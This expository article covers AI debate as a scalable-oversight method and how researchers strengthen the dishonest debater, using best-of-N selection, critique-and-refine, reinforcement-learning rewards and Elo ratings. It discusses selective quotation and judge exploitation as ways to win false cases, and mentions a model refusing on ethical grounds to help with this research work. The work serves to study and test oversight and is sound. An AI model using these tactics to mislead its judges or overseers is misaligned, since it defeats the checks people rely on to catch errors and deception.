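# Optimizing dishonest debaters: best-of-N, reinforcement learning and persuasiveness ratings

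## Why a debate test needs a strong dishonest side

AI debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two AI models argue before a judge, and the judge decides which of two answers is right, or whether a single answer is right. The judge may be a person or another model, and is usually weaker or less informed than the debaters. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Debate belongs to the field of scalable oversight, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes as the study of whether an overseer with limited resources can still evaluate and steer a more capable system.

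Such methods are needed because of how developers now train language models. A person or another model rates an answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works only if the rater can tell a good answer from a convincing bad one. Debate is meant to help raters judge answers they could not evaluate alone. Each debater has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case, and the judge only has to check the flaws they point out. For example, someone who could never write a long program can still run it on an input that a critic says will crash it.

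When a question has a right answer, the honest side is the debater defending it and the dishonest side is the debater defending a wrong answer. These labels describe positions, so a model on the dishonest side isn't necessarily lying. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge reaches the correct verdict.

Judge accuracy can be high simply because the dishonest side argued badly. Developers train their models to be honest, and a model that has to defend an answer it recognises as wrong will sometimes concede mid-debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme case in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where the dishonest side always concedes and judge accuracy is 100%, but the method is still useless. Occasional concessions also raise measured accuracy. If the dishonest side concedes in a share *c* of debates and the judge picks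 correctly with probability *p* in the rest, measured accuracy is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. When *c* is 0.4 and the judge guesses at random in the remaining debates (*p* = 0.5), measured accuracy is 70%.

Oversight exists for cases where a model is sincerely mistaken or is trying to deceive its overseers, and in those cases it would not make those concessions. So researchers strengthen their debaters before they test the judge. They may use best-of-N, which generates many candidate arguments and picks the one that a scoring model rates most convincing, or reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself by rewarding it for winning.

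Khan and colleagues advise against the simpler approach of telling the dishonest debater that its answer is false and suggesting deceptive strategies. A model told that it is arguing for a falsehood is more likely to concede, and any difference in behaviour between the two debaters could show the judge which one is dishonest. Outside an experiment, nobody knows which answer is wrong, so nobody would know which debater to give the special instructions. The researchers therefore give both debaters nearly identical prompts.

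### Assigned sides, and proposer against critic

In the older of the two main formats, the experimenter takes a question with two possible answers and assigns one to each debater. Khan and colleagues run three rounds, and in each round both models write at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. After the third round, the judge reads the whole transcript and picks an answer. Each argument is limited to 150 words because model judges tend to favour longer arguments regardless of quality. Ansh Radhakrishnan of the AI company Anthropic used a simpler version in its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, in which each model writes one opening statement and never sees its opponent's, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with each other.

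Every assigned-side debate has exactly one honest and one dishonest side, and the experimenter knows which is which. This makes the format convenient for studying how well models defend falsehoods, but it is somewhat artificial because the model doesn't choose what it defends. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) adds a variant called open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other defends the remaining answer.

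Most tasks that people want AI to do are open, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, rather than a choice between two answers. In the proposer–critic format, the proposer produces an answer to an open task, and the critic argues against it or assesses it. The judge then decides whether the answer is correct. In the version used for training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so whatever one gains the other loses. Some protocols stop after the critique, while others, including one in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), give the proposer a rebuttal.

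In this format, the dishonest side is the proposer when the proposal is wrong, and the critic when it attacks a proposal that is right. A demanding test therefore needs a proposer that can defend its own mistakes well and a critic that can make sound work look faulty.

Open tasks also add a second measure, proposer accuracy, which is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, whatever the judge decides. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, say this matters in practice because, after training, people would typically use the model's proposal without staging a debate. The two measures can move in opposite directions, for example if a proposer improves at mathematics while the judge gets worse at telling which of its solutions are right.

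Experimenters disagree about whether the critic must always attack. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with the proposer, arguing that neither model should have to defend a position it believes is false. This makes the critic more of a checker than an advocate. In the discussion under *When does debate help a weak judge*, a forum post about this kind of debate, a reader objected that the set-up is a grader with extra scaffolding and leaves the adversarial case untested. The authors accepted that their form of debate was not adversarial. The objection seems right about the dishonest side, because a critic that may agree with a correct answer doesn't have to argue against the truth, so the test doesn't measure how well it can do so.

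### Consultancy

Experimenters test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. The judge can usually question the consultant, but nobody else can point out what it leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits Michael and colleagues with introducing the comparison in 2023.

In the standard version, the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time and the incorrect answer the other half, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores exactly 50%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) describe this as a worst-case model of training on human feedback, where the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Khan and colleagues give a consultant 300 words per argument and each debater 150, so that the judge sees at most 900 words over three rounds either way.

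The half-and-half rule makes consultancy a fairly easy opponent for debate to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A real assistant would mostly argue for what it takes to be true. Open consultancy models this by letting the consultant choose its answer. If the consultant is right nine times in ten, a judge who always believes it scores 90% without catching any of its errors. Elasky and colleagues prefer the open version as a baseline because it has no critic but does not force the consultant to argue for falsehoods.

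### Hiding the text, or using a weaker judge

Researchers cannot yet test human judges with superhuman debaters, so they have to create a gap between judge and debater artificially, for example by withholding information from the judge. The standard task comes from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Only the debaters can read the passage.

Khan and colleagues use science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 5,000 words. They keep only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly and that fewer than half of the readers limited to 45 seconds answered correctly. Each question originally had four answers, of which they keep the correct one and the "best distractor", the wrong answer that readers found most plausible. A long story usually contains several passages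 that seem to support a good distractor, so a model defending it can cite them and has less reason to give up. By contrast, Khan and colleagues think it is very hard to construct a persuasive case for the wrong answer to many mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

The judge learns about the story only through the debaters, who choose what to quote. A program checks each quotation against the text. In the version by Khan and colleagues, it ignores punctuation and capitalization, looks for an exact match, and labels the quotation as verified or unverified. The prompt tells the judge to trust only verified quotations. Without a check like this, a debater could make up a different story in which its own answer was true.

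In one debate, the two sides disagree over whether a story's narrator regards a man named Ildwar Gorb as a hero. One debater quotes the narrator's curt dismissal of Gorb. The program can confirm that the narrator says those words, but not whether he changes his mind about Gorb later in the story. If he does, the opponent has to find and quote that passage. Selective quotation is therefore the dishonest side's main tactic on this task, and the check does nothing to prevent it.

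The other way to create a gap is to use a less capable model as the judge and let it see everything. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class debates mathematics and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judges. In some runs they also turn off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limit its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it is unlikely to solve the problem alone.

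An information gap and a capability gap test different things. When a text is hidden from the judge, the judge has to rely on the debaters, and the experimenter can use the best available model as the judge. But a better verdict may only mean that a debater revealed the relevant paragraph. Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that the long-run difference between people and superhuman AI will probably extend to reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and that experiments should include gaps of those kinds. A capability gap comes closer to that difference, but a judge that can nearly solve the task may ignore the debate and rely on its own answer. With a capability gap, the dishonest debater can also no longer hide an inconvenient passage and must persuade a judge who can see the whole problem to accept a false claim.

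### What "equally optimized" can mean

An experimenter might strengthen both sides and report having optimized them equally. "Optimized equally" has at least three meanings, which can describe quite different experiments.

Optimizing both sides equally most often means giving them **the same budget**, with the same amount of the same method. For example, each side draws sixteen arguments and keeps the best, or each supplies about half of the examples in every training batch. It could also mean **the same gain in strength**, where each side's persuasiveness rises by the same amount from its own starting point, or **the same final strength**, where both sides end up equally good at debating.

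An invented example shows how equal budgets, equal gains and equal final strength differ. Suppose the honest side starts at 60 on a persuasiveness scale and the dishonest side at 40. Giving each side sixteen arguments to choose from might raise them to 70 and 65. The budgets are equal, but the honest side gains 10 points and the dishonest side 25, and the honest side is still ahead. To equalize the gains, the experimenter would have to stop the dishonest side at 50, perhaps by allowing it fewer arguments. To equalize final strength, the experimenter would have to give the dishonest side a larger budget, enough to reach 70.

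In an assigned-side debate, judge accuracy is the honest side's win rate. Defining equal final strength as each side winning half of the debates between them would therefore fix accuracy at 50% and leave nothing to test. Strength has to be measured another way, for instance by a model's record when it argues both sides of every question. Anthropic's update uses "equally strong" in roughly this sense when it treats two copies of one model as equally strong. It also rates the same model separately on correct and incorrect answers, and by that measure two copies arguing opposite sides may differ in strength.

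Whether equal optimization is a realistic test is disputed, and the answer depends on which of these equalities the test needs. A developer training models on questions without known answers can equalize only the budget, since nobody can tell which side should get more. Someone who wants to learn whether optimization in itself gives the truth an advantage needs to compare the gains. Someone worried about a model that deceives on purpose will want a dishonest side at full strength, however much optimization that takes.

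There are three competing views about what happens when both debaters are optimized equally. The first is that truth gains an advantage, because skill helps a debater more when defending a sound case or attacking a false one. The second is that the dishonest side remains weaker despite the equal budget, because models trained for honesty may start out as poor advocates of falsehood. Kenton and colleagues raised this worry about their own debaters in 2024. The third and most pessimistic view is that optimization mainly teaches both sides judge exploitation, also known as judge hacking, which means winning through the judge's biases or errors instead of the merits of the argument.

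## How best-of-N, critique-and-refine and reinforcement learning strengthen a debater

Best-of-N strengthens a debater by choosing among the arguments it produces, and critique-and-refine adds a rewrite after criticism. Neither method changes the model itself. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, so that its first draft is already more persuasive.

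### Best-of-N, step by step

Khan and colleagues run best-of-N afresh in every round, separately for each debater. With N = 16, a round goes like this:

1. The debater writes 16 arguments from the same prompt. To make them differ, the researchers raise the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are, from 0.4 to 0.8.
2. A program strips out the debater's private notes and checks every quotation against the story.
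3. The program adds each argument to its own copy of the transcript. Where the opponent's argument for that round would go, it inserts a placeholder: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
4. A scoring model, which like the judge has not seen the story, reads each copy and picks answer A or B. The program records the log probability that the scoring model gives to the debater's own answer.
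5. The argument with the highest log probability enters the debate, and the program discards the other 15.

A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means more confidence. In the debate about Ildwar Gorb, for instance, two candidate arguments were both for the claim that the narrator does not see him as a hero. One scored −0.00015, or a probability of 99.98%, and the other scored −0.048, or about 95%, so best-of-N ranks the first higher.

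Khan and colleagues keep arguments within the 150-word limit by asking for about 100 words and rejecting drafts under 70 or over 150. They generate three drafts for every one they need, so best-of-16 can take 48 drafts. If too few pass the filter, they use rejected drafts to make up the number, shortening any that are too long.

GPT-4-Turbo is both the scoring model and the main judge in these experiments. Debaters gained most in persuasiveness when the same model scored and judged their arguments, so some of the gain probably comes from fitting the arguments to one judge's preferences.

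### What the placeholder leaves out

The placeholder contains no evidence, so the scoring model rates each argument almost as if nobody opposed it. That explains why both arguments about Gorb scored above 95%. An argument can look conclusive on its own but fail once the opponent quotes the next paragraph of the story. Best-of-N with a placeholder can't distinguish such an argument from one that would still be convincing after a reply.

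The omission matters less in the last round, because debaters write simultaneously and neither could have seen the other's final argument. The transcript also already contains the opponent's real arguments from earlier rounds. In the first round, the best opening may be one that leaves the opponent with no good reply two rounds later, but the procedure picks the opening that looks strongest at the time.

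Anthropic used the same shortcut in its 2023 experiments, with a placeholder that only stated the opponent's answer, and found that the shortcut worked well enough. Its update also describes a fuller alternative, in which each side writes N arguments and the experimenter keeps the one from each side that wins most often against the other side's arguments. With 16 arguments a side, that means judging 256 pairings instead of scoring 32 arguments.

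Arcadia Alignment avoids the placeholder by generating real critiques and rebuttals for every candidate solution. With 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, this takes about 52,500 model calls and costs about $500 per question.

Using a placeholder for the opponent's reply may hold back the dishonest side more than the honest side. A case built on selective quotation depends on the opponent missing the passage that refutes it, and best-of-N with a placeholder never tests whether the opponent would find that passage. Selecting against real replies could favour a less striking argument that is harder to refute. If so, the usual procedure produces a weaker dishonest debater than selecting against real replies could from the same number of drafts.

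### How strongly best-of-N selects

Once an experimenter has scored a large pool of arguments, there is no need to generate new ones to see what a smaller or larger selection would do. Arcadia Alignment calculates the result directly. Let *N* now stand for the size of the pool, and *n* for the number of arguments drawn from it with replacement, meaning that the same argument can come up twice. Rank the pool from 1 for the lowest score to *N* for the highest. The probability that best-of-*n* picks the argument with rank *r* is

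(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The term (*r*/*N*)ⁿ is the probability that all *n* draws have rank *r* or lower. Subtracting the probability that they all have rank *r* − 1 or lower leaves the probability that *r* is the highest rank drawn. With a pool of 50, a single draw picks the top argument 2% of the time. Best-of-10 picks it 18% of the time, and picks one of the top ten 89% of the time. An argument in the middle of the pool, at rank 25, has about a 0.03% chance of being picked.

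As *n* grows, the result depends on fewer arguments, so estimates become noisier. At *n* = 50 in the same pool, the top argument has a 64% chance of selection, and one lucky or mislabelled argument can swing the result. For this reason, Arcadia Alignment keeps most of its selections at best-of-10, well below its pool size of 50.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of the formula for a model that can produce any finite number of outputs. They also show that best-of-*n* outscores a single fresh draw at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, because all *n* + 1 outputs come from the same model and the fresh one has a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of being the best. For *n* = 16 the ceiling is 94%. This ceiling applies to the scoring model's ratings, not to how often a debater can win.

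### Distance from the original model

Researchers often express the amount of optimization as a distance between the original model and the optimized one, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the logarithm of how much more likely an output has become, averaged over the optimized model's outputs. A divergence of zero means that the output probabilities haven't changed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

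The standard formula for the divergence under best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. It follows from describing each output by its percentile *u*, the share of the model's outputs that score below it. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while the best of *n* draws has density *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹, so an output at percentile *u* becomes *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The logarithm of that factor is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*. The divergence is the average of this logarithm over the selected outputs, and log *u* averages −1/*n* among them, which gives the formula. At *n* = 16 the divergence is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats.

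Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues later proved that it is only an upper bound, and that the true divergence can be much smaller. For a model with two equally likely outputs, best-of-*n* can at most make the better output certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, whatever *n* is. The formula gives 1.84 nats at *n* = 16 and grows without limit as *n* increases.

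The correction makes little difference to debate. The formula is inaccurate when the same output is likely to be drawn more than once. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ. With 16 draws and a δ of one in a million, the error is under 0.0005 nats. Any particular 100-word argument is normally far less likely than one in a million.

The formula helps explain why extra drafts bring diminishing returns. The divergence is 0.64 nats at *n* = 4, 1.84 at *n* = 16 and 2.50 at *n* = 32, so going from 16 drafts to 32 adds about as much divergence as going from one to four. Performance may grow even more slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) finds that performance rises roughly with the square root of the divergence, until the amount of data used to train the scoring model becomes the limit. By that rule, performance improves by 0.80 units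 from one draft to four, 0.56 from four to 16 and 0.23 from 16 to 32. The rule comes from experiments with learned scoring models on ordinary tasks, so it is only a rough guide to debate.

Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare optimization methods, so it can't reliably show whether two debaters optimized in different ways received the same amount of optimization. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. Best-of-*n* stays close to the original model, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence is unrelated to the reward. A model can change its style considerably without becoming more persuasive, and a small, well-aimed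 change can make it much more persuasive.

### Why equal budgets can give unequal gains

Even when both sides use the same method and move equally far from the original model, they can gain different amounts. With best-of-16, for example, both move about 1.84 nats, but each side's gain depends on how many of its arguments were persuasive to begin with.

Suppose an argument for the wrong answer has a 5% chance of persuading a judge who hears no opposing case, and an argument for the right answer has a 60% chance. Suppose also that the drafts are independent and that the scoring model always selects a persuasive draft if there is one. Best-of-N then fails only when every draft fails. With 16 drafts, the dishonest side fails with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, so its success rate rises from 5% to 56%. The honest side fails with probability 0.4¹⁶, which is less than one in a million.

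| Drafts per argument | Dishonest side succeeds | Honest side succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 2 | 10% | 84% |
| 4 | 19% | 97% |
| 16 | 56% | over 99.99% |
| 64 | 96% | over 99.99% |

With four drafts, the honest side gains 37 percentage points and the dishonest side gains 14. With 16 drafts, the dishonest side gains 51 points and the honest side only 40, because the honest side has almost nothing left to gain after the first few drafts. Two experimenters using the same model and questions could therefore report opposite findings about which side benefits more if one stopped at four drafts and the other at 16.

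Changing the unit of measurement can also reverse which side appears to gain more. Best-of-16 multiplies the dishonest side's odds of success by about 24 (from 19 to 1 against to slightly better than even) and the honest side's by more than a million. The success rates in the table are also measured without an opponent. Two debaters can't both persuade the judge in the same debate, so these rates can't be read directly as win rates.

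Real drafts aren't independent, so the gain from best-of-N depends on how successful arguments are spread across questions. With an average success rate of 5%, best-of-16 raises the rate to 56% if 5% of arguments work on each question. If 10% of arguments work on half of the questions and none work on the other half, it raises the rate to only 41%. If every argument works on 5% of the questions and none works on the rest, it doesn't raise the rate at all.

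The same reasoning applies to concessions. If a dishonest debater concedes at random in 40% of its drafts, a set of 16 will almost certainly include one in which it keeps arguing its side, and the scoring model will rate that draft higher. If it always concedes on the same questions, best-of-N has no better draft to select for those questions.

An unreliable scoring model hurts the dishonest side more. In the example, an honest debater has an average of nine or ten persuasive drafts out of 16, so even an unreliable model can still easily pick one. A dishonest debater has fewer than one on average. In 37% of cases it has exactly one, and the scoring model has to pick it out from 15 unpersuasive drafts.

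Khan and colleagues found signs of this pattern in practice. When GPT-4-Turbo scored 16 candidate arguments, the gap between the best and the worst was wider on the incorrect side. They suggest that a model has many poor ways to argue for a wrong answer, and that best-of-N discards them. For consultants, who argue without an opponent, selection also raised the success rate more when they defended the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier training, which had made them good at arguing for correct answers and left more room for improvement on incorrect ones. That explanation fits the arithmetic, but it comes from consultancy, and a debater's gain also depends on how well its best argument stands up to a reply.

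### Critique-and-refine

Best-of-N can only pick from what the debater happened to write. Critique-and-refine tries to improve a draft by pointing out what is wrong with it. Khan and colleagues combine it with best-of-N in the following procedure:

1. The debater writes one or more arguments, and the scoring model picks the most persuasive.
2. A critic model, which can read the story, writes several critiques of that argument.
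3. A second scoring model is asked whether each critique is helpful, yes or no. The program keeps the critique with the highest log probability of "yes".
4. The debater reads that critique and writes one or more new versions of its argument.
5. The first scoring model picks the most persuasive new version, which enters the debate.

The critic here helps the debater, unlike the critic in the proposer–critic format. It looks for repeated or unverified quotations, passages that accidentally help the other side, and useful passages the debater overlooked. Khan and colleagues limit each critique to 150 words and two points. When they allowed five points, the debaters tried to act on all of them and exceeded their own word limit.

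The published critique-and-refine algorithm selects its final argument only from the rewritten versions, so a bad rewrite can replace a good original. Best-of-N avoids this risk because adding a draft to the pool can't lower the pool's highest score.

Critiques also caused problems for the dishonest debater in particular. A critic that has read the story may ask for evidence that does not exist, and debaters conceded more often after receiving such advice. To reduce these concessions, Khan and colleagues restated the assigned answer when asking for a rewrite, told the debater not to concede, and let it ignore suggestions that would weaken its case. They also told the critic to keep its advice constructive and, where no quotation supported the answer, to suggest a strategy that did not need one.

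Dishonest debaters were also more likely to mention in their arguments that they were responding to a critique. A judge could have learned to treat this as a sign of dishonesty, so the researchers rejected any rewrite that contained the word "critique". Claude 2.1 sometimes refused on ethical grounds to improve an argument, and the researchers then used the original.

To compare the methods fairly, Khan and colleagues count calls to the debater and the critic. Critique-and-refine uses 16 calls for four first drafts, eight critiques and four rewrites, the same number as best-of-16. It made debaters more persuasive than unoptimized ones, but best-of-16 did better. Khan and colleagues conclude that writing a useful critique is harder than recognizing a good argument.

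Critique-and-refine had looked better in early results because its rewrites were longer and the judges favoured length. In a separate test, debaters told to write 200 or 300 words received higher ratings than debaters told to write 100. The strict word limit removed much of the advantage from length.

GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness stopped rising beyond best-of-16. That could reflect the diminishing returns described above, but the researchers also raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 for best-of-32, and they suspect that the extra variety produced worse arguments. The choice of model mattered more than either technique, and GPT-4-Turbo debaters generally did better than the others.

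### Rewards for training a debater

Some simpler ways of teaching a model to debate have worked poorly. Khan and colleagues put transcripts of past debates, with the winner marked, into Claude 2.1's prompt. Eight examples helped slightly and 32 made it worse, while best-of-8 did far better than either. They also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to imitate human debaters, which improved it, but it still debated worse than Claude 2.0.

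Reinforcement learning trains a debater on a judge's reactions to the debater's own arguments, so it does not need examples of good debating. In self-play, copies of one model take both sides, so the model practises defending right and wrong answers equally often. The central design choice is how to turn the judge's verdict into a numerical reward.

Anthropic's 2023 runs based the debaters' reward on the judge's logits, regardless of which answer was correct. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, the difference is 2.2, so the debater for A receives +2.2 and the debater for B receives −2.2. If the judge is undecided, both receive zero.

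Each debate supplied two examples, one for each side, for training a single model, a version of Claude 2. At first Anthropic added a bonus from a separate preference model that rated each argument, but later runs without the bonus gave similar results, so rewarding the model for winning was enough. In some runs the researchers used the correct answers to train the judge at the same time, so the debaters had to persuade a judge that kept changing. Using best-of-N to select among several arguments from a trained debater made it more persuasive still.

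In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), an easier method to run that trains a model on pairs of texts, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They first taught an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to imitate human and GPT-4 debaters, then trained it on pairs of its own speeches.

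DPO was designed for single replies, but the debates Arnesen and colleagues study have two turns, and a first speech may win or lose because of what follows it. They therefore branch each debate by picking one side and generating two versions of its speech each time it speaks. The opponent replies to each version separately. After two turns there are four complete debates, and the researchers record the judge's confidence in the chosen side for each. A second-turn speech gets the confidence from the one debate it appears in, and a first-turn speech gets the average from its two debates. Each branching debate yields three pairs of speeches, one from the first turn and two from the second.

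Standard DPO records only which speech in a pair is better. Arnesen and colleagues also use how much better it is. If the judge's confidence is *C*₀ after one speech and *C*₁ after the other, they set a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first:

σ(γ(*C*₀ − *C*₁)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

The constant γ is 7 for debate. If one speech leaves the judge 80% confident and the other 60%, the target preference is 80%. If the confidences are 70% and 69%, the target is 52%, so the model learns very little from a difference that may be noise. Standard DPO would treat the first speech as the clear winner in both cases.

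Training then brings the model's own preference close to this target. The model's preference is

σ(β(log[π(*y*₀)/π₀(*y*₀)] − log[π(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₁)])).

Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to a speech *y*, and π₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it. The formula compares how much more likely each speech has become since training began. The constant β, set at 0.5, controls how far the model can drift from the starting model, and a small extra term keeps the probability of the better speech from falling.

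Arnesen and colleagues also tried rewarding the logarithm of the odds, as Anthropic had done. That reward gives about as much credit for raising the judge's confidence from 90% to 99% as for raising it from 50% to 90%. A debater trained this way won 42% of its debates against one trained on plain confidence. Rewarding the logarithm of the confidence did about as well, at 41%. All three versions beat standard DPO. The differences between the three are modest and come from one small model and one training method, so they are weak evidence about whether Anthropic's choice was wrong for its own runs.

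The training made the model more persuasive. The fully trained debater won an average of 67% of debates against versions of itself from different stages of training, compared with 31% for the model trained only by imitation. Head to head, it beat that earlier model 82.5% of the time.

In their 2026 experiments on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues base rewards on the judge's votes instead of token probabilities. The proposer's reward is *r*, its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. Because the two rewards add up to one, the game is constant-sum. Subtracting one half from each would make it zero-sum without changing either player's best strategy. Any rebuttal earns the proposer the same reward as the original solution.

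Votes let the judge reason at length before deciding, whereas a logit taken from a single token captures only an immediate reaction. But votes are less precise, because eight of them allow only nine possible scores, and once all eight favor a debater, a better argument cannot raise the score.

The rewards do not always add up to one, because Kenton and colleagues subtract a penalty when a critique or rebuttal exceeds its word limit. They introduced the limit after critics in early runs began to win almost every debate with longer and longer critiques. A player that fails to separate its private reasoning from its public answer receives −1 instead of its reward.

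One model plays both proposer and critic, and the judge stays fixed. To work out which turn affected the outcome, the training procedure picks a turn at random, keeps everything before it unchanged, and generates several alternatives from that point. This serves the same purpose as the branching debates of Arnesen and colleagues. Each training batch is about half proposer turns and half critic turns.

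### What each method costs

Best-of-N and critique-and-refine leave the weights unchanged and need no preparation, but the experimenter pays for them again with every argument. Reinforcement learning is expensive at first and cheap afterwards. Leaving aside the drafts that fail the length filter, the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Changes the weights | Cost before the first debate | Cost of each argument |
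|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | No | None | 16 drafts, 16 scorings |
| Critique-and-refine (4 drafts, 8 critiques, 4 rewrites) | No | None | 16 texts, 16 scorings |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | A training run | 1 draft |

A three-round debate between two best-of-16 debaters takes 96 drafts and 96 scorings, compared with six drafts and no scoring for ordinary debaters. The experiment by Arnesen and colleagues gives a rough idea of when training takes less computation than best-of-16. They collected 7,512 pairs in each of two rounds of training, using branching debates with nine speeches and four verdicts each, for a total of about 45,000 speeches and 20,000 verdicts. A best-of-16 debater would write about 45,000 drafts to produce 2,800 arguments, enough for one side of about 930 three-round debates. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to update the weights, which Arnesen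 and colleagues reduced by training small add-on matrices instead of the whole model. Kenton and colleagues trained every weight of a much larger model, and to keep training stable they had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of the one they used without a critic.

A trained model may also discover a tactic on one question and use it on thousands of others, even if the tactic was too rare in the model's original output for 16 drafts to find. Best-of-N can't do this because it starts from scratch on every question. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limitation of using best-of-N as a low-compute preview of training, since training might pick up a trick that works on the judge regardless of the question.

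However, best-of-N is more convenient than reinforcement learning for studying the two sides separately. An experimenter can give the honest side four drafts and the dishonest side 64, then change those numbers without retraining. In self-play training, both sides share the same weights, so what the model learns while defending wrong answers may also help it defend right ones. Strengthening only one side would normally require a separate model for each.

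## Win rates and Elo ratings: what a persuasiveness score measures

Researchers test whether best-of-N or training has made a debater more persuasive by measuring its win rate, which is the share of debates in which the judge picks the answer it defended. They don't need to know the correct answers to count wins, so they can also measure persuasiveness on questions that have no answer key.

A debater's raw win rate depends on which answers it happens to be assigned as well as on its skill. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When both sides wrote at the same time, the judge picked the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, so a debater that happened to be assigned the favoured answers would have looked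 very persuasive.

Khan and colleagues therefore run every match twice. The debaters swap the answers they defend for the second run, and each debater's score is the average of its two win rates. Suppose a debater wins 80% of its debates when it defends the correct answers and 40% when it defends the incorrect ones. Its average is 60%, so it is more persuasive than its opponent, although its win rate with the incorrect answers alone would suggest the opposite.

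### From win rates to ratings

A win rate only compares two debaters. An Elo rating, a system that began in chess, gives each debater a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts who will win. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the expected win rate of the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Two debaters with equal Elo ratings should each win 50% of their debates. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a debater with a 400-point lead should win ten debates for each one it loses, or 91%. A 200-point lead gives 76%. Only the gaps between ratings affect these predictions, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change nothing. Khan and colleagues set Claude 2.1 without optimization at zero. On that scale, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 has a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 has −60, a gap of 201 points, so GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of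 debates between them.

In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues divide rating gaps by 500 instead of 400, so a 200-point lead on their scale means a 72% win rate. Multiplying their gaps by 0.8 makes them comparable with those of Khan and colleagues.

Chess federations update ratings after every game. In the usual rule, given in *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), the new rating is the old one plus *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), *E* is the expected win rate and *K* sets the step size. With *K* = 32, a player expected to win 76% of the time gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss. Updating after each game suits people, whose skill changes over the years, but it makes the final ratings depend on the order of the games. *When Elo Lies* (2026), a study of Elo scores for competitive programming, lists the order of submissions among the settings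 that can drastically change a language model's score.

A debater's skill doesn't change while its weights stay fixed, so the order of its debates doesn't matter. Debate researchers therefore collect all the results first, then search for the ratings whose predictions best fit the observed win rates. Khan and colleagues minimize the squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. Kenton and colleagues maximize the likelihood of the results, which they found worked better with few games. The choice matters most for lopsided matches. Squared error penalizes predicting 99% when the true figure is 90% as much as predicting 59% when it is 50%. The likelihood method penalizes the first mistake about nine times as heavily as the second.

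### Cross-play and Swiss tournaments

Fitting ratings requires debates between different debaters, known as cross-play. Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters, made from four language models with varying amounts of best-of-N and critique-and-refine. Pairing every debater with every other would have required 190 matches. Each match covers 291 questions, each debated twice with the sides swapped, so all 190 would have required about 110,000 debates.

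They held a Swiss tournament instead, which works like this:

1. The researchers rank the debaters by expected strength, using smaller trials.
2. Each debater plays the closest one in the ranking that it has not yet met.
3. The debater that wins more debates, counting both assignments of sides, gets one point.
4. The researchers re-rank the debaters by points and start the next round.

Four rounds took 40 matches, or about 23,000 debates. The points only determine who plays whom, and the ratings come from the detailed win rates in all 40 matches.

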